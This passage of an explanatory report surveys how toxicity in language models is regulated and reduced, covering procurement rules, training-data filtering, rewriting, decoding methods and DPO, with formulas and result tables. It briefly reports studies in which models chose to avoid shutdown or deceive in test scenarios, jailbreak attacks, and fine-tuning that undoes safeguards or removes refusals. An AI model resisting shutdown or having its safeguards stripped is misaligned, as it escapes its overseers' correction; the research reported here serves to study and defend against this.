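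The final clause became mandatory on October 19, 2026, and is much milder. It drops the list of principles and calls for "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. The government still reserves the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. The Pentagon's own guidance, issued on October 20, describes compliance with the White House directives as mandatory and supplies contract templates that officials can adapt, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

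"Ideological" is at least as vague as "toxic", and both words leave a lot of discretion to whoever applies them. Rules for government purchases could also affect private users. Ball and Hackemann suggest that companies may apply the strictest country's rules everywhere to avoid the expense of separate versions, and a company that wants federal contracts might likewise apply the government's rules to the models it offers everyone.

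Neither the European Union nor the United Kingdom has a general ban on rude chatbots. The EU's AI Act requires providers to tell people that they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious, and bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template for this summary includes a general description of how they removed illegal content, but no threshold like China's. EU countries must criminalise public incitement to racial or religious hatred, but an insult such as calling a pupil stupid is usually legal. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to act on illegal content that people report. This duty covers a chatbot's posts on a social network more clearly than its private conversations.

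The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 applies to search services and to services where users share content with each other. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in 2024 that chatbot text a user shares on such a service is treated like text written by a person. Companies must deal with illegal content for all users and protect children from bullying and from abuse based on characteristics such as race or religion. Before the law passed, the government dropped a planned duty on material that is legal but harmful to adults. The Act as passed left a gap for chatbots that only talk privately with one user and don't search the web. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers.

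An ordinary insult to an adult is therefore mostly left to companies in both places, as it is in the American private market.

### Proposals for a more legitimate line

The simplest proposal is for companies to publish their rules, as OpenAI does. A novelist can then find out whether a refusal was a policy or a mistake, and critics can argue with the policy. Wang and Göksel also want a process for appealing against what a model suppresses. But outsiders can hardly check whether a company has described its training honestly, because retraining a large model to test the description would be prohibitively expensive. Even developers who release their models' parameters often describe their data filters only vaguely.

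Outside auditors could check some of this without a company's cooperation. An auditor might ask a model for a limerick mocking a left-wing politician, then for the same limerick about a right-wing one, and compare the refusal rates over several hundred pairs. OMB's memo mentions similar tests. Ball and Hackemann want standard benchmarks of this kind to measure suppressed information and political bias across many countries. But someone has to decide which pairs deserve equal treatment. OpenAI deliberately allows a roommate advertisement that excludes parents and forbids one that excludes white people. An auditor who recorded that as bias would be disagreeing with OpenAI about ethics, which testing can't settle.

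Another approach is to involve more people in writing the definition. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. *Jury Learning* (Gordon and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that predicts how individual raters would judge a comment, so a developer can choose whose views count. When practitioners used it to choose more diverse groups of raters, 14% of classifications changed.

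Choosing the participants is difficult because the choice can decide the outcome. Suppose members of a targeted group each have an 80% chance of calling a certain comment toxic, and other people have a 30% chance. A jury of 12 with two members from the group will produce an average of 4.6 votes for "toxic", short of a majority. With eight members from the group, the average is 7.6. Both juries are defensible, since the first roughly represents the public and the second represents the people the comment is about. Somebody still has to choose between them, and a panel of Americans has no obvious authority over users in Brazil.

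Ball and Hackemann also want more competition, because no single model is ever likely to be fully neutral. If several companies set different limits, users can compare them and leave the ones they dislike. This works only if the companies differ. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, relays a Washington Post analysis of about 29 sensitive issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did so 43% of the time and gave both sides 47% of the time, but never gave only the right-leaning view. Those results are secondhand and concern political opinions, but companies that train on similar text and fear similar scandals could easily converge on one definition of toxicity too. The thousands of altered open-weight models add some variety, though mostly for people who want no limits at all.

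## Removing toxic text from training data

Deleting toxic text from a training corpus makes models less toxic, but it also makes them worse at recognising abuse. It does not reliably produce a civil model, which makes permanent deletion harder to justify. In one experiment, models trained on more abusive text were easier to make polite.

### How much toxic text there is

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify 3 million web pages. They took a million each from Common Crawl, a huge archive of the web, and from C4 and FineWeb, two corpora made by cleaning Common Crawl. They counted a page as toxic if it promoted something harmful, and as topical if it only discussed it, as a history of riots does. GPT-4o classified 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages as toxic, 2.1% of the C4 pages and 3.9% of the FineWeb pages.

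Most of those pages aren't abusive. The count includes pornography, health misinformation and guides to buying drugs. Pages that promote hatred or violence are only 0.2% of the Common Crawl sample and 0.3% of each of the others. In C4 and FineWeb, about ten times as many pages discuss hatred and violence without promoting them, so a filter that can't tell them apart would delete roughly ten useful pages for each hateful one. Even GPT-4o found only 61% of the pages that experts had labelled as promoting hatred or violence, and 27% of the pages it put in that category didn't belong there. Many of the errors were on pages that only reported a hateful incident.

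The figures also depend on the unit of text counted, such as a sentence or a page. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that 3.39% of sentences in BabyLM, a small corpus for experiments, are toxic or hateful. If a long page contains a single abusive sentence, deleting the whole page also removes a lot of harmless text.

### Deleting, rewriting and labelling

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which deletes any document that contains a word on a list. The developers of the original C4 used a public list of obscenities, as Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. A blocklist is fast and takes little computation, but it deletes a whole novel for one swear word and misses abuse that uses none of the listed words.

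A classifier with a score threshold, like DeepMind's training filter, can do better because it takes the surrounding words into account. Long documents are a problem for tools like Perspective, which were trained on short comments. To test Perspective on web pages, Mendu and colleagues split each page into 500-character pieces and used the highest score. With a threshold of 0.4, it found only 51% of the toxic pages, partly because their definition of toxicity includes misinformation and other content that Perspective was not built to detect.

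Developers can also delete a fixed share of documents. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, describes scoring documents with a separate toxicity classifier for each language and removing the 5% with the highest scores. This approach only requires the classifier to rank documents correctly, so a score of 0.9 doesn't have to mean a 90% chance of toxicity. But it removes 5% of the documents in every language, however little of the text is toxic. If hateful pages were as rare in that corpus as in FineWeb, they would make up at most 6% of the deleted documents.

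Blocklists and classifiers also work well together. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) combined them to remove text related to biological weapons. Their program kept every document with fewer than two listed terms and sent the rest to a classifier. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so running it took less than 1% as much computing as training the model. A developer could use the same design for toxic text.

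Rewriting keeps the document and changes the offensive part. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a language model a toxic passage and tell it to write a polite version with the same meaning. A smaller model, which they have trained on hate speech, predicts each next token alongside it. If the small model favours a token much more than the main model does, the program makes that token less likely. The strength of this correction is

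α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ)),

where δ measures how far the two models' predictions differ. When they agree, α is 0 and nothing changes, and as they diverge it approaches 1.

The program then produces several rewrites and keeps the one with the highest value of λ(1 − *t*) + (1 − λ)*s*, where *t* is the rewrite's toxicity score, *s* is its similarity in meaning to the original, and λ sets how much each counts. With λ = 0.5, as in the main experiments, a rewrite with a toxicity of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.825, which beats the 0.80 of a more faithful rewrite with a toxicity of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.90.

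Some rewriting adds an explanation. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) turn a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. The conversation adds a moral, but the excerpt they print omits the place and the date.

Labelling keeps toxic text in the training data but marks it. One version attaches a toxicity score to every passage. The developer then starts each prompt with the score for civil text, and the model continues with civil text. Maini and colleagues instead insert a special marker throughout harmful passages, so that it makes up about 5% of their length. As the trained model writes, a program checks how likely each possible continuation is to lead to the marker and drops the half most likely to do so.

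Suppose a newspaper's court report quotes one slur used by the defendant. A blocklist deletes the report, while a classifier with a high threshold probably keeps it. Rewriting may replace the slur with something milder, so the model learns about the trial but not what the defendant said. Labeling the report as toxic preserves the full text, but may also teach the model to associate court reporting with abuse.

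### What deletion achieves

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) compared deletion with other methods in *IF-GUIDE*. They trained models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text. The comparison was unusually fair because they replaced whatever they deleted with harmless text, so every model had the same amount to learn from. The results below are for a model with a billion parameters. Toxicity probability is again based on 25 continuations per prompt. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 18.7 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 18.7 equally likely tokens.

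| Method | Toxicity probability, harmless prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.85 | 18.7 |
| Blocklist | 0.26 | 0.64 | 18.5 |
| Classifier, deleting above 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 18.6 |
| Post-training on preferences, no deletion | 0.17 | 0.69 | 19.1 |
| Penalty on toxic tokens | 0.03 | 0.10 | 22.2 |

Filtering with a classifier cut toxicity by about 40% without visibly worsening the prediction of ordinary text. The benefit is real, but the test favored filtering because the same classifier was used to select text for deletion and to score the results. Post-training did slightly better than filtering on harmless prompts and clearly worse on toxic ones. For the tutor, whose pupil writes nothing rude, these results give no reason to prefer filtering to post-training.

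The penalty in the last row is Coalson and colleagues' own method, and it works by using the toxic text instead of deleting it. They first estimate how much learning each token in the corpus would raise the probability of toxic continuations compared with harmless ones. They then select the worst tokens, up to 2% of the total, and reverse the training signal for them. For a document with ordinary tokens *O* and toxic tokens *T*, the quantity to minimise becomes

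−Σ_{*j* in *O*} log *p*ⱼ + Σ_{*j* in *T*} log *p*ⱼ,

where *p*ⱼ is the probability the model gave to token *j*. The model still learns to predict the ordinary tokens, but now it also learns to avoid the toxic ones.

This method reduced toxicity far more than deletion did, but the model's perplexity rose from 18.7 to 22.2, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a story passage fell from 51% to 46%. This may be partly because the penalty, log *p*, keeps falling as *p* approaches zero, whereas the ordinary term, −log *p*, can't fall below zero. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of a token that the model already almost never uses. The method did much less damage when the team applied it to existing models in a shorter round of extra training. Perplexity then rose by at most 0.5%, and toxicity probability still fell by a factor of about 4 to 8.

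A model trained on text without insults can still generate one, such as "you're too stupid for fractions", because most of its words are harmless and common. Deleting abusive documents makes such sentences rarer in the training data but doesn't teach the model to avoid them.

### What deletion costs

Longpre and colleagues ran the largest documented set of experiments on training data at the time. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on corpora that differed in age, quality, sources and toxicity. For the toxicity experiments, they removed documents from C4 based on their Perspective scores, trained a new model on each version, and then fine-tuned and tested it on many question-answering tasks. The changes below are relative to a model trained on unfiltered C4.

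| Documents deleted | Text remaining | Average change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| The least toxic, below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% |

Models trained on more heavily filtered data produced fewer toxic continuations, but they were also worse at recognising toxic text after training for that task. This is a drawback for moderators, who need models that can recognise abuse. The model that did best on every recognition test was trained on data from which the least toxic documents, rather than the most toxic, had been removed.

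Longpre and colleagues suggest that the losses in question answering may come from having less text, whatever its content. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* supports that explanation with a control that their larger study lacked. Deleting all the toxic sentences slightly lowered the model's performance, and deleting the same number of harmless sentences lowered it by the same amount, but the model's bias fell only when the deleted sentences were toxic.

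The amount of text can't fully explain this, though, because deleting the least toxic 8% improved question answering. The loss of books may be part of the explanation. In the Pile, another corpus that Longpre and colleagues tested, books were the most toxic source and among the best written. Leaving them out reduced toxic generation by about 6%, more than leaving out any other source, but also lowered question-answering performance by 2.7%. A toxicity filter that removes novels for their swearing and sex scenes also removes some of the best-written text in the corpus.

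Each row of the table describes a single model, so the small changes at 0.95 and 0.9 could be chance. The steady decline at lower thresholds is less likely to be chance. A light filter probably reduces ability very little, and a heavy one reduces it modestly.

Longpre and colleagues also found that filtering training data for *quality*, by keeping text that resembles Wikipedia and books, improved question answering but made the models more toxic. Nearly all developers use a filter like this, so it may cause some of the toxicity they later try to suppress.

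### Adding toxic text on purpose

Few people use a base model directly, so its toxicity matters less than that of the post-trained model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether training a model on more toxic text makes it easier to detoxify afterwards.

Their reasoning starts with how a model represents concepts. One can picture a model's activations at any moment as a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in that space. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles and some have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as

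*E*ᵢ = maxⱼ |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* other than *i*,

where *v*ᵢ is a vector of length 1 pointing in the concept's direction. The product *v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ is the cosine of the angle between two directions. Entanglement is therefore 0 for a concept at right angles to all the others, and 1 for a concept that lies along the same line as another one.

If three concepts lie in a two-dimensional space and their lines are evenly spread, 60° apart, each has an entanglement of cos 60°, or 0.5. No other arrangement makes the largest of the three values smaller. Moving one concept further from the other two from this arrangement lowers its entanglement but raises theirs. For example, if toxicity is 80° from both of the others, and they are 20° apart, its entanglement is 0.17 and theirs is 0.94.

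Steering a model away from toxicity can also make its writing stiff and formal. If the directions for toxicity and informal English have a cosine of 0.94, pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity also moves them 9.4 units away from informality. With a cosine of 0.17, they move only 1.7 units away from informality.

Li and colleagues expected rare concepts to be more entangled, and first tested this in a four-dimensional toy model that had to learn twelve patterns. The directions of patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped more with others. As the team added examples of the rare patterns, the overlap fell towards the level of the common ones.

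They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on the same amount of C4 and added posts from 4chan in steps of 5% from 0 to 25%. They trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance. As the share of 4chan grew, the models became better at detecting toxicity, and a moderate amount also improved their general knowledge.

The team trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the activations of different parts of these larger models, but didn't measure entanglement directly. When 25% of a model's training data came from 4chan, the classifiers were on average about one percentage point more accurate than when none did, and classifiers for more parts of the model had high accuracy. This suggests a clearer internal representation of toxicity, though the average difference is small.

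Differences in behaviour were much larger. The next table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. The toxicity figures are Perspective scores, from 0 to 100, for the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts each from RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, a collection of harmless and toxic statements about minority groups.

| Method | ToxiGen: C4 only | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: C4 only | Loss: 10% 4chan |
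|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Polite instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without any correction, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic, as expected. With weak steering, it was less than half as toxic as the other model on ToxiGen, and its loss barely changed. Prompting it for respectful output alone also made it less toxic than the other model, without increasing its loss.

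Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity, but it also made the models much worse at predicting text. The 4chan model's loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means that it gave the correct next token, on average, only about 54% of the probability it had given before. For the model trained only on C4, the figure was 76%. The same steering strength therefore damaged the 4chan model more, so comparing the two models row by row is a little misleading.

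It is fairer to compare the two models at similar loss. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model is still far less toxic, scoring 8.2 at a loss of 2.85, against 19.8 at 2.88 for the other model. On RealToxicityPrompts, the same settings give 14.3 and 13.3, so the advantage disappears. With weak steering, an advantage of a few points remains. Training on 4chan therefore has a large benefit for statements about minorities and a modest one on the more general test.

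As with steering, the 4chan data helped when Li and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, a form of post-training in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. After this training, the model with no 4chan data scored 29.7 for toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, and the model with 10% scored 13.0. With ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the 4chan data lowered toxicity by only about two points. The team also attacked the models with automatically generated jailbreaks. Under strong steering, 38.5% of the attacks succeeded against the 4chan model and 46% against the other, but the difference is 15 prompts in 200 and could easily be chance.

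Li and colleagues overstate their results when they call them a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text. With steering, their models were least toxic when 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and results worsened above that share, but they expect the best share to differ for other models. Their largest corpus had 25.7 billion tokens, and Olmo 3's developers used more than 200 times as many. Li and colleagues also added the 4chan posts to C4 without removing anything, so the models given 4chan data were trained on more text. Training a model on C4 plus the same amount of harmless forum chat would show how much of the benefit came from the toxic content.

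The baseline Li and colleagues used, C4, is a fairly ordinary cleaned corpus in which about 0.3% of pages promote hatred or violence. A developer deciding whether to run a toxicity filter is choosing between a share like that and a slightly lower one, and the study did not compare the two. Its finding that adding a great deal of abuse can help doesn't prove that deleting a small amount does harm.

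The benefit also depends on someone applying the steering. With an open-weight model, anyone can switch it off, leaving a model more toxic than one trained without the toxic text. This is much less of a worry for a company that keeps its model on its own computers.

### Good examples compared with fewer bad ones

Several other experiments are consistent with Li and colleagues' results, though most measured something other than rudeness. Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and tested how often the models complied with harmful requests. In a demanding version of the test, they gave each model safety training and then harmless extra training on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals.

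A model trained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of the requests. Training only on the safest text raised the rate to 43.8%. Adding rewritten versions of moderately harmful text lowered it to 33.6%, and adding refusals based on the most harmful text lowered it to 25.1%. With lessons on why such requests are wrong, the rate was 20.0%, and with the markers it was about 8%. The markers had to be present from the start of training, because a model trained with them only later still complied about 30% of the time.

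Maini and colleagues conclude that a model must be trained on harmful material to learn how to respond to it. Their results fit that explanation, but each step also added a large amount of purpose-written text. A model trained on thousands of polite refusals will probably refuse more often, whatever else is in its corpus. The comparison most relevant to deletion, between unfiltered and safest-only text, showed a difference of five points.

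In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied stories and articles about AI systems that deceive or defy people, rather than toxic text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and asked them what an AI assistant would do in thousands of situations, such as when it could avoid being shut down. A model trained on unfiltered text chose the bad option 45% of the time. Deleting most discussion of AI from the training data reduced this to 31%. Keeping that discussion and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the corpus, reduced it to 9%.

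Adding good examples therefore helped much more than deletion, and most of the benefit remained after post-training. Tice and colleagues also found a result similar to the 4chan one. Before post-training, a model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI chose the bad option slightly more often than the model trained on the ordinary corpus, but after post-training it did so less often. These experiments did not involve insults or slurs. A similar experiment on toxicity might add thousands of scenes in which somebody answers an insult calmly, and compare the result with deleting the insults.

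Shao and colleagues measured toxicity itself. Rewriting reduced the toxicity probability of GPT-2 XL from 0.54 to 0.18. Their abstract reports a reduction from 0.42 to 0.18, but 0.42 is the result of the best earlier methods they compared, not of the untreated model. Toxicity also fell a lot in newer models with about 7 billion parameters. Llama 2, for example, went from 0.59 to 0.16.

These results are weaker evidence about pretraining than the title implies, because Shao and colleagues took finished models, which had already learned from the original web text, and trained them further on rewritten hate speech. GPT-2 XL's continuations also became more repetitive, with a measure of distinct two-word sequences falling from 0.43 to 0.22, and Llama 2's perplexity more than doubled. A model that repeats a few safe phrases will get a good toxicity score. The classifier that scored the outputs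 was also used to help choose the rewrites, which is the same circularity that affects Perspective.

Rewriting a whole web corpus would also take far more work than rewriting one collection of hate speech. The *BabyLMs* experiment applied rewriting before pretraining on a small scale. A large model rewrote nearly all the toxic sentences, and performance rose slightly. But bias fell much less than after deletion, possibly because the rewriting model added its own biases.

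### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues had clear success filtering text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models lacked most of the targeted knowledge and showed no measurable decline in other abilities. An attacker can usually undo a post-training safeguard with a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. However, they could use dangerous facts supplied in the prompt.

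O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensity to explain why filtering works so well there and so poorly against toxicity. Knowledge, in their sense, is precise and comes from a few documents. A model can't guess how to make a particular virus spread more easily, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. A propensity is a tendency to behave in some way, such as being rude or complying with a harmful request, and it requires no precise information. They suggest that models may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it, as Li and Maini argue, but that this applies only to propensities.

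They offer this as speculation, and the evidence for it is mixed. In its favour, when they retested Maini's models, the filtered versions were not consistently harder to corrupt with further training. Even with DeepMind's most aggressive filter, the model often continued toxic prompts with abuse. However, filtering clearly affects propensities. It reduced toxicity by about 40% in Coalson's experiment and bad choices by a third in Tice and colleagues' study. The hypothesis is more plausible if it means that the effect of filtering is incomplete and may not last than if it means that filtering has no effect.

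A simpler explanation is that toxicity filters miss more of the text they are meant to remove. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately deleted too much, while Perspective missed about half of the toxic pages in Mendu's test. A model can still learn to be abusive from the toxic text that such a filter leaves in the corpus.

An experiment could separate these explanations by filtering both kinds of text equally thoroughly. Researchers would delete 50%, 90% and 99% of the abuse from separate copies of a corpus, and the same shares of some technical subject from other copies. They would train a model on each copy, then train it further on small amounts of the text removed from that copy. If the hypothesis is right, even the model trained without 99% of the abuse should become abusive after a few hundred examples, while the one trained without 99% of the technical subject should need many thousands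 to learn it. If both learn the removed material at similar speeds, the filters probably explain the difference.

Some toxic language, such as obscure slurs and coded insults, also involves knowledge that a model has to learn from somewhere, unlike general contempt. This allows a narrower test of filtering, which should permanently remove the model's knowledge of obscure slurs but only temporarily reduce its contempt. That would serve moderators badly, because they need to recognise new slurs, and the model would lose knowledge that could help them while its contempt returned.

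The size of the model may matter too. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. The filtering worked better on larger models. On medical text, their largest filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered one trained with 7,000 times less compute. They could still train the filtered models to behave as intended on medical questions, so a model that lacks knowledge of a subject isn't always harder to correct. If O'Brien's hypothesis is right, repeating the experiment with insults instead of medicine would produce a much smaller gap, which a little further training could close at any model size.

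## Constraining what a trained model says

Even a model trained on thoroughly filtered data can build an insult out of ordinary words, so developers also limit what a trained model writes, using controlled decoding, post-training, steering or guardrails. Each method can greatly reduce toxicity, but they differ in how they affect the rest of the model's writing and how easily someone can undo them.

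### Changing the odds of each word

Before choosing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Controlled decoding adjusts the scores while the model writes, without changing the model itself.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, did this with two helper models. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on 1.4 million online comments that no rater had called toxic, and another on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the raters had called toxic. The probabilities for the next token then become

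softmax(*z* + α(*z*⁺ − *z*⁻)),

where *z* stands for the base model's scores, *z*⁺ for the civil helper's, *z*⁻ for the toxic helper's, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, the text so far is "My brother is a complete", and α is 2, the value Liu and colleagues used.

| Next word | *z* | *z*⁺ | *z*⁻ | New score | Probability before | Probability after |
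|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 67% | 9% |
| mystery | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 24% | 67% |
| genius | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 9% | 24% |

The helpers raise the scores of "mystery" and "genius" equally, so "mystery" keeps the lead it had in the base model. Both helpers have also learned the style of online comments, and subtracting one from the other cancels most of it. When the team replaced the civil helper with the base model, the output's perplexity rose from 32 to 52.

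With both helpers, GPT-2's toxicity probability on 10,000 non-toxic prompts fell from 0.52 to 0.13, while perplexity rose from 25 to 32. The method needs only the base model's scores, so the team could also apply it to a version of GPT-3 that they had no other access to, where toxicity probability fell from 0.52 to 0.11. People noticed a smaller difference when they compared single continuations. They rated the DExperts version as less toxic only 10% more often than the reverse, probably because most pairs contained nothing toxic.

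A later test was much less favourable. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) reran DExperts on 1,199 especially provocative prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, at a low temperature, which makes the model nearly always choose its most likely token. DExperts reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in three attempts only from 64% to 56%. One likely reason is that it first discards tokens with little probability in the base model. If an obscenity has nearly all the probability, this leaves the helpers no civil alternative to promote.

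Saglam and Kalogerias's own method, TIDE, changes the prompt instead. A model receives each token as an embedding, a list of numbers, and small changes to those numbers can alter the continuation even though they still correspond to the same words. TIDE generates a continuation, scores it with Perspective, tries *N* small random changes to the embeddings, and estimates the direction in which toxicity rises:

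*g* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [(Φ(*X* + μ*U*ᵢ) − Φ(*X*)) / μ] *U*ᵢ.

Here *X* is the prompt's embeddings, *U*ᵢ is a random change, μ is its size, and Φ is the toxicity score of the resulting continuation. Changes that raise the score get a positive weight, and those that lower it get a negative one. TIDE then moves the embeddings a step opposite to *g* and repeats the process until the score drops below 0.5. On GPT-2 Large this took about three rounds on average. The whole search took at most 9 seconds, compared with about 1 second for a rival method.

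The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 64% to 0.3%, and perplexity rose from 4.1 to 5.5. The toxicity result looks nearly perfect partly because TIDE searches until the text passes Perspective's test, and Perspective was also used to grade the outputs. When Saglam and Kalogerias graded them with Detoxify instead, TIDE still did better than competing methods at similar perplexity. But the method inherits the scorer's false alarms, such as the one about salmon farming.

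### Training on preferences

Post-training changes the model's parameters, so the model needs no helpers or repeated attempts when it answers. One common approach trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjusts the language model to earn higher rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which the previous section mentioned, skips the reward model. Each training example consists of a prompt *w*, a preferred continuation *y*⁺ and a worse one *y*⁻. The quantity to minimise is

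−log σ(β log *P* − β log *N*), with *P* = π(*y*⁺|*w*)/π₀(*y*⁺|*w*) and *N* = π(*y*⁻|*w*)/π₀(*y*⁻|*w*).

In this formula, π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under the original model, and β is a constant. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the civil continuation and halves that of the toxic one, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63.

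In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to GPT-2 Medium. They created 24,576 training pairs by having the model continue Wikipedia sentences twice, once normally and once while PPLM steered it towards abusive text. About 6,000 of these pairs were enough to train the model. On the same 1,199 provocative prompts, the average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

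Commercial post-training covers many more kinds of request. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) includes results for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. The model avoided unsafe output in 99.6% of OpenAI's standard tests for hate and related content, but those tests had become too easy to be informative. In a set of longer conversations that OpenAI chose to be difficult, it avoided unsafe output in 89.5% of those about non-violent hate and 83.2% of those about threatening harassment. It presumably fails much less often in ordinary use.

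### What post-training leaves in place

Lee and colleagues studied how DPO reduces toxicity in GPT-2. Each layer of a model contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the activations, in proportion to how strongly the text triggers it. In GPT-2, some of these vectors make abuse more likely. One promotes words such as "idiots", "stupid" and "smug". DPO left these vectors practically unchanged. Instead, it made many tiny adjustments across the layers, which shifted the activations so that text triggered the toxic neurons less strongly. The model's capacity for abuse remained, and Lee and colleagues could bring the abuse back by reactivating the neurons.

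Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, studied four models and found that this explanation was incomplete. In one test, they set the 256 most toxic neurons in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to their activation levels after DPO. The average toxicity score, this time from Detoxify, fell from 0.488 to 0.482, while full DPO lowered it to 0.245. The toxic neurons therefore accounted for about 2.5% of the effect in Gemma, and at most 24% in any of the models. The rest came from small shifts in neurons throughout the model. Slightly more than half of all neurons moved away from toxicity and the others moved towards it, leaving a net reduction. This corrects Lee and colleagues on where the change happens, but supports their broader point that DPO leaves most of the original mechanisms intact.

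Toxicity is hard to remove from a model because it is spread widely across it. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that a method similar to one developed for erasing dangerous knowledge worked poorly on toxicity, and proposes a method that acts on several layers at once.

Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, tried to remove the capacity for abuse instead of bypassing it. They trained a small classifier to tell from a model's activations whether a token came from a toxic or a civil continuation. At the same time, they trained the language model to make the two kinds of activations indistinguishable, while keeping its predictions on civil text close to the original ones. In models of up to about 2 billion parameters, toxicity fell somewhat further than with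 DPO. Jailbreaks and retraining also brought less of it back, but retraining still restored some, so the method did not fully erase the capacity. Gemma's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, did not fall.

People modify open-weight models for ordinary reasons, such as improving a model's German, so it matters how long the effect of post-training lasts. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) took models that their developers had already post-trained and fine-tuned them on general-purpose examples that were not meant to be toxic. Google's post-training had cut Gemma 2 2B's share of toxic outputs from 6.6% to 0.6%, and the extra fine-tuning raised it to 6.0%. Toxicity rose in five of the six models. The exception was Llama 2 7B, which post-training had improved the least among the models the team could compare with a base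 version. The toxicity rates are high because many of the prompts were chosen for severity.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less predictable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a fine-tuned Mistral model whose average toxicity was only about 0.3, although some outputs scored far higher. A single test can easily miss such outputs.

Removing a model's refusals, however, doesn't always make it abusive. Hawkins and colleagues tested a popular version of Gemma 2 2B altered to stop it refusing, and only 0.8% of its outputs were toxic, compared with 10% for an "uncensored" Llama 2.

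Ordinary fine-tuning may undo DPO's suppression of toxic language by reactivating what DPO bypassed. That would explain why so little training is enough, but none of this evidence proves it. Bypassing also has an advantage, because a model that still represents abuse internally can recognise it, as a moderator needs to do.

### Steering the activations

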